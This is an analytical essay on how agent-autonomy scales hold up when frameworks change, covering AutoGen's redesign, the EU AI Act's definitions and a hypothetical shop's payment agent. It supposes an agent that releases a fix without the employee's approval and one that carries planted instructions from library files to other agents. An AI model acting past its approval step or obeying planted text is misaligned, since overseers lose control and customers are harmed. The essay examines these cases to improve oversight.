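| A setting for human input: always, at termination or never | A "user proxy" agent that only takes input from the user and has no such setting | A request that pauses the workflow until somebody answers |
| A limit on rounds or automatic replies | A maximum number of turns, or a separate condition for stopping | By default, the agent calls tools until it has an answer. Some multi-agent designs have a limit on rounds |
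| Whether code execution is off | A separate agent that runs code | A code interpreter that the developer adds as a tool |
| Logs, displays and custom reply functions | Streams of messages, and custom agents in place of reply functions | Add-on code, called middleware, that can record or block actions |

Someone who applied the old instructions literally to a version 0.4 application would get wrong grades, which would tend to be too high. Cihon and colleagues gave the higher autonomy grade for orchestration when a developer had set no limit on rounds or replies, and for actions unless the developer had turned code execution off. Suppose two agents in a new application only chat, and the application stops them after ten messages. Someone looking for the old settings would find neither and would grade the application "higher" on both attributes. By the definitions, it should be "middle" for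 orchestration and "lower" for actions.

A careful human grader would notice that the code looked unfamiliar. The risk of missing this is greater with AI-assisted grading, which Cihon and colleagues propose for extending their method to all open-source AutoGen applications.

The definitions of the levels held up much better than the instructions for applying them. The question "Does the agent consult the user?" is as clear for Agent Framework as it is for version 0.2. But the reviewers answered it by looking for a named setting, which is specific to one architecture. A functional scale can therefore still apply after a redesign even if the test for it no longer works.

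### Small changes that a user might not see

In version 0.2, a chatbot that used tools needed two agents, one to request a tool and another to run it. In version 0.4, one agent does both. The migration guide's example is a bot that reports the weather, and the user's role is the same in both versions. On a scale that counted components, the bot's score would have halved. The older version might also have been misclassified, because the agent that ran the tools was called a "user proxy", which suggests human involvement, although the example configured it never to ask a human for anything.

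Microsoft told developers that the assistant and user-proxy agents in version 0.4 behave similarly to their predecessors. This is a company's assurance about its own product, and agents that behave similarly may still differ in some ways.

The later move from AutoGen to Agent Framework changed when an agent stops by default, which could matter a great deal to a user. AutoGen's assistant agent stops after one round of tool calls unless the developer raises the limit. According to Microsoft's migration guide, the corresponding agent in Agent Framework keeps calling tools until it can return a final answer. The code that creates the two agents is nearly identical.

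If the shop ran such an agent by itself, the old version might run the payment test and hand the result to the employee, who would decide what to do next. After a line-by-line conversion, the agent might run the test, edit the code, test again and release the fix before the employee saw anything. It would have gained autonomy without anyone deciding to give it more. A functional scale can describe this change correctly only if somebody checks the agent's level again after the conversion.

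Agent Framework also changed what an arrow in a workflow diagram means. In GraphFlow, an experimental part of AutoGen, an arrow showed which agent acted next, and every agent received every message. In the new workflows, an arrow carries a message to a particular recipient. An engineer could draw the same diagram for both systems, in which one agent reads library files, a second writes the patch and a third releases it. In GraphFlow, the third agent would receive the first agent's messages, including any planted instructions the first agent had copied from a file. In the new workflow, the third agent would receive only what the second sent. A control-flow scale would put both systems at the same level, although their exposure to planted instructions differs.

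Even the simplest architecture, the fixed workflow, changed form. Version 0.4 dropped the built-in function for running chats in a fixed sequence because developers found it inflexible and could join the steps with ordinary code. Agent Framework restored a built-in way to run a fixed sequence. A reader who identified fixed workflows by the original function would have missed some of those built in the meantime.

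An auditor who reads "built with AutoGen" in an architectural record also needs the package and version number to know which settings to look for. Microsoft kept a separate branch for version 0.2, and it lost control of one of the packages through which people install AutoGen, so later releases of that package come from somebody else.

### How common planner–executor builds remain

If models come to do their own planning, scales that depend on a separate planner will apply to fewer agents. One sign of this came in February 2025, when OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach its deep research tool to plan web searches and change course as results came in. Work that a developer might once have put into orchestration code went into training the model instead. This evidence is OpenAI's own description of one product.

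Planner–executor systems are still being built. In their survey of agent security, Shahriar and colleagues found them to be the most common arrangement among multi-agent systems, though less common than single agents that plan and act in one loop. Because the survey covers research papers on one subject, it provides little evidence of how often companies use each design, and the dominance of single agents doesn't by itself show a recent shift towards them.

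Microsoft's Agent Framework 1.0 supports both approaches. It includes fixed workflows and Magentic-One, a design in which a manager agent coordinates specialists. A preview feature also lets developers build a larger workflow around GitHub Copilot or Claude Code, which run their own loops and planning. The shop could keep its five fixed stages and hand the third to such an agent. The system as a whole would still follow a script, but a model would choose every step within the third stage.

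These features show only what developers can build, but they suggest that developers are combining architectures as well as replacing one with another. Combined architectures are hard to place on a scale that gives each system one architectural level.

### Why the EU dropped its list of techniques

Legislators also have to choose between naming a technique and naming a function, and the EU tried both while it was writing the AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and that its developers had made with at least one technique from an annex. The annex had three entries:

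- machine learning
- approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and methods of search and optimisation

The Commission wanted the definition to be technology-neutral and future-proof. It added the list for legal certainty, so that a company could check whether the law applied, and proposed to update the list as technology changed.

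The list was so broad that, read literally, it could cover a spreadsheet that uses ordinary statistics to predict next month's sales. It could also become too narrow, because a product that used a new technique would fall outside the law until the Commission amended the annex. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU removed the annex and kept a shorter reference to techniques, while the European Parliament preferred a definition close to the OECD's.

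The final Act, adopted in 2024, has no list. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Its recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, mention legal certainty, agreement with international definitions and room for rapid technological change.

The final definition is much closer to a functional one than the 2021 proposal, but it still depends partly on how a system produces its outputs. The same recitals give machine learning and logic-based approaches as examples of what makes inference possible, and they exclude systems that only follow rules written entirely by humans. A program whose engineers wrote every rule for choosing a manoeuvre could therefore fall outside the definition, while a trained network that chose the same manoeuvres would fall inside.

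### A technical threshold that the EU kept

The Act uses a technical measure for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As adopted, it presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

The developer can estimate this number from its own records. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 90 days (about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds), the total is 10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵, roughly three times the threshold. No comparably simple calculation shows how much harm a model could do.

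The threshold will become outdated because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computation. The EU prepared for this by letting the Commission amend the threshold and designate models below it on other grounds. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk.

An architectural fact could have the same use in a scheme for agents. The limit of 60 tool calls in the shop's record is easy to check, and an insurer could decide to inspect any agent with a higher limit. But defining the employee's role by that number would be a mistake, because an agent that makes 60 calls might stop for her approval at every one or at none.

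### The legal argument over neutrality

Lawyers were arguing about technology-neutral rules long before AI agents. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, distinguished several aims behind the term. People may want the law to regulate effects instead of means, to treat online and offline conduct alike, to avoid favouring one technology, or to last. These aims can conflict with legal certainty, since a more abstract rule tends to last longer but can be harder to interpret. Koops therefore favoured abstraction only as far as a rule could remain reasonably certain.

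Functional scales involve the same trade-off. The criterion "The user approves consequential actions" will apply to agents that nobody has designed yet, but the employee and the auditor may disagree about which actions are consequential. They would have much less room to disagree about "The release tool refuses any call without an approval", but that criterion wouldn't apply to an agent with no release tool.

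In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) distinguished laws that apply in the same way whatever technology people use from laws that concern one technology and are neutral only between ways of implementing it. The scale of user roles from Feng and colleagues is close to the first kind of neutrality, and NVIDIA's scale is closer to the second. NVIDIA's levels apply only to systems that call AI models, but within that group they don't favour any company's software. An architectural scale may therefore survive a change of supplier but fail when the underlying technology changes, so calling it "not neutral" can be too crude.

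Two American legal scholars have questioned whether technological neutrality is desirable. Ohm (2010), in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, objected that neutral wording can extend the government's powers to new technologies that legislators never debated. He saw an advantage in laws that name a technology, because they stop fitting when the technology changes and the legislature then has to reconsider the subject.

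For agents, the argument suggests that a scale's failure can be useful. When AutoGen's settings disappeared, anyone who relied on them had a reason to ask whether the agent's autonomy had changed too, and it might have, given the new default for tool calls. A functional label would not have prompted that question. But the failure is only useful if somebody notices it. A statute that no longer fits will probably come up in court, whereas a grading program can keep rating every new application "higher" without anyone noticing the problem.

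*Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) draws on copyright law, where courts have had to apply general terms such as "copy" and "public performance" to technologies that legislators hadn't foreseen. Neutral wording spares the legislature from rewriting the law, but it can leave judges to settle questions its drafters never considered. "User" is a similarly general term in agent scales. Feng and colleagues let it cover another AI agent as well as a person, so "the user approves every edit" doesn't guarantee that a human approves the edits.

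### Functional scales age too

The first edition of J3016, in 2014, tied its levels to "driving modes", types of driving such as merging onto a motorway or crawling through a traffic jam. A feature that worked on motorways but only in daylight was hard to describe in these terms. The 2016 edition replaced driving modes with the operational design domain, which can also include weather, time of day and other conditions.

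SAE International changed the scale again in 2021. Earlier editions had allowed vehicles designed to run without a driver on board only at Levels 4 and 5. The 2021 edition also allowed them at Level 3, provided that a person elsewhere could respond to the vehicle's requests and to obvious failures.

These revisions were milder than the changes to the AutoGen settings. J3016 has kept its six levels since 2014 and still defines them by who performs which part of the driving. The committee changed the vocabulary and included a case it had previously excluded. Still, anyone comparing classifications from different years has to know which edition each one used.

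Remote fallback also weakens the assumption that one person looks after one machine. If a single remote worker covers five Level 3 cars and two of them ask for help at once, she can take over only one. Each car could be correctly classified as Level 3 even though there are too few workers to cover them all.

Scales built on user roles have this problem in a more ordinary form. Suppose the shop now runs 20 agents on different parts of its code, and one employee approves all their edits. If each agent makes 15 requests a day and a careful review takes four minutes, she has 20 × 15 × 4 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, of reviewing to do each day. She is still labeled the approver of every agent, but she can't do the job. The label was accurate and useful when she had one agent to watch, and it can become misleading without any change to the agents' software.

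The scale could be fixed without abandoning roles. The shop could publish the number of agents per approver beside the level, or classify the whole group of agents and describe what the approver does for the group. Cursor's experiments with hundreds of agents suggest that the scale will need such an addition. But if the approver reviews only a sample of the edits, she is no longer an approver of the rest, and the level should change.

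### Rebuilding the payment agent

The table compares how three scales would apply to several forms the shop's rebuild could take. The component count represents any scale that ranks agents by their separate parts.

| What the shop changes | User's role | NVIDIA's level | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner that revises its plan gives way to a single loop, and every approval stays | Approver before and after | 3 before and after | Two become one |
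| A planner with a frozen plan gives way to a single loop, and every approval stays | Approver before and after | No clear level, then 3 | Two become one |
| The employee could edit the old planner's plan, but can only accept or reject the loop's actions | Collaborator becomes approver | 3 before and after, if the old planner could revise its plan | Two become one |
| The new loop can reach the release tool without going through the approval step | Approver in name, observer in practice | 3 before and after, if the old planner could revise its plan | Two become one |
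| The single loop stays, but the employee now supervises 20 agents | Approver before and after | 3 before and after | One before and after |

Some architectural scales survive a redesign better than others. A component count fails in the simplest case, because it shows a large change even though the employee has the same decisions to make and the model has about as much freedom as before. NVIDIA's scale does better because it measures how freely the model chooses the next step, and both builds leave that choice open. Hugging Face's stars fall between the two, since the same rebuild could take the agent from three stars to two.

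When the shop stops using a fixed plan, text in a library file can influence which step the agent takes next. The scale based on the user's role misses this change because the employee still approves every release. NVIDIA's scale reflects the change, although none of its levels properly fit the old design. The architectural record would describe the change more exactly, with new entries for the control flow and for what the model reads before it chooses a step.

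Only the functional scale reflects the employee's loss of power to edit the plan. Under the old build, she could add an invoice check to the plan before work began. With the loop, she can reject a bad edit but can't direct the order of the work. Her role has changed because the new build removed the plan through which she directed the agent. The level should change because she lost that power, and it would have stayed the same if the shop had given her another way to direct the agent.

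A missing approval step is the most dangerous case. The old orchestration code might have paused whenever the executor asked to release a patch. In the new agent, the model calls the release tool directly, and nobody remembered to carry the pause over. Customers pay the wrong price however the level is defined, but the employee's role depends on the definition. She is still the approver, and the agent has a fault, if the level describes design intent, as in J3016, but she has become an observer if it describes what happens.

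The insurer therefore can't keep the old level just because the scale is functional. It needs to know what the shop intended and have evidence that the new build does it. The auditor could start by repeating her test in which nobody answers the approval request.
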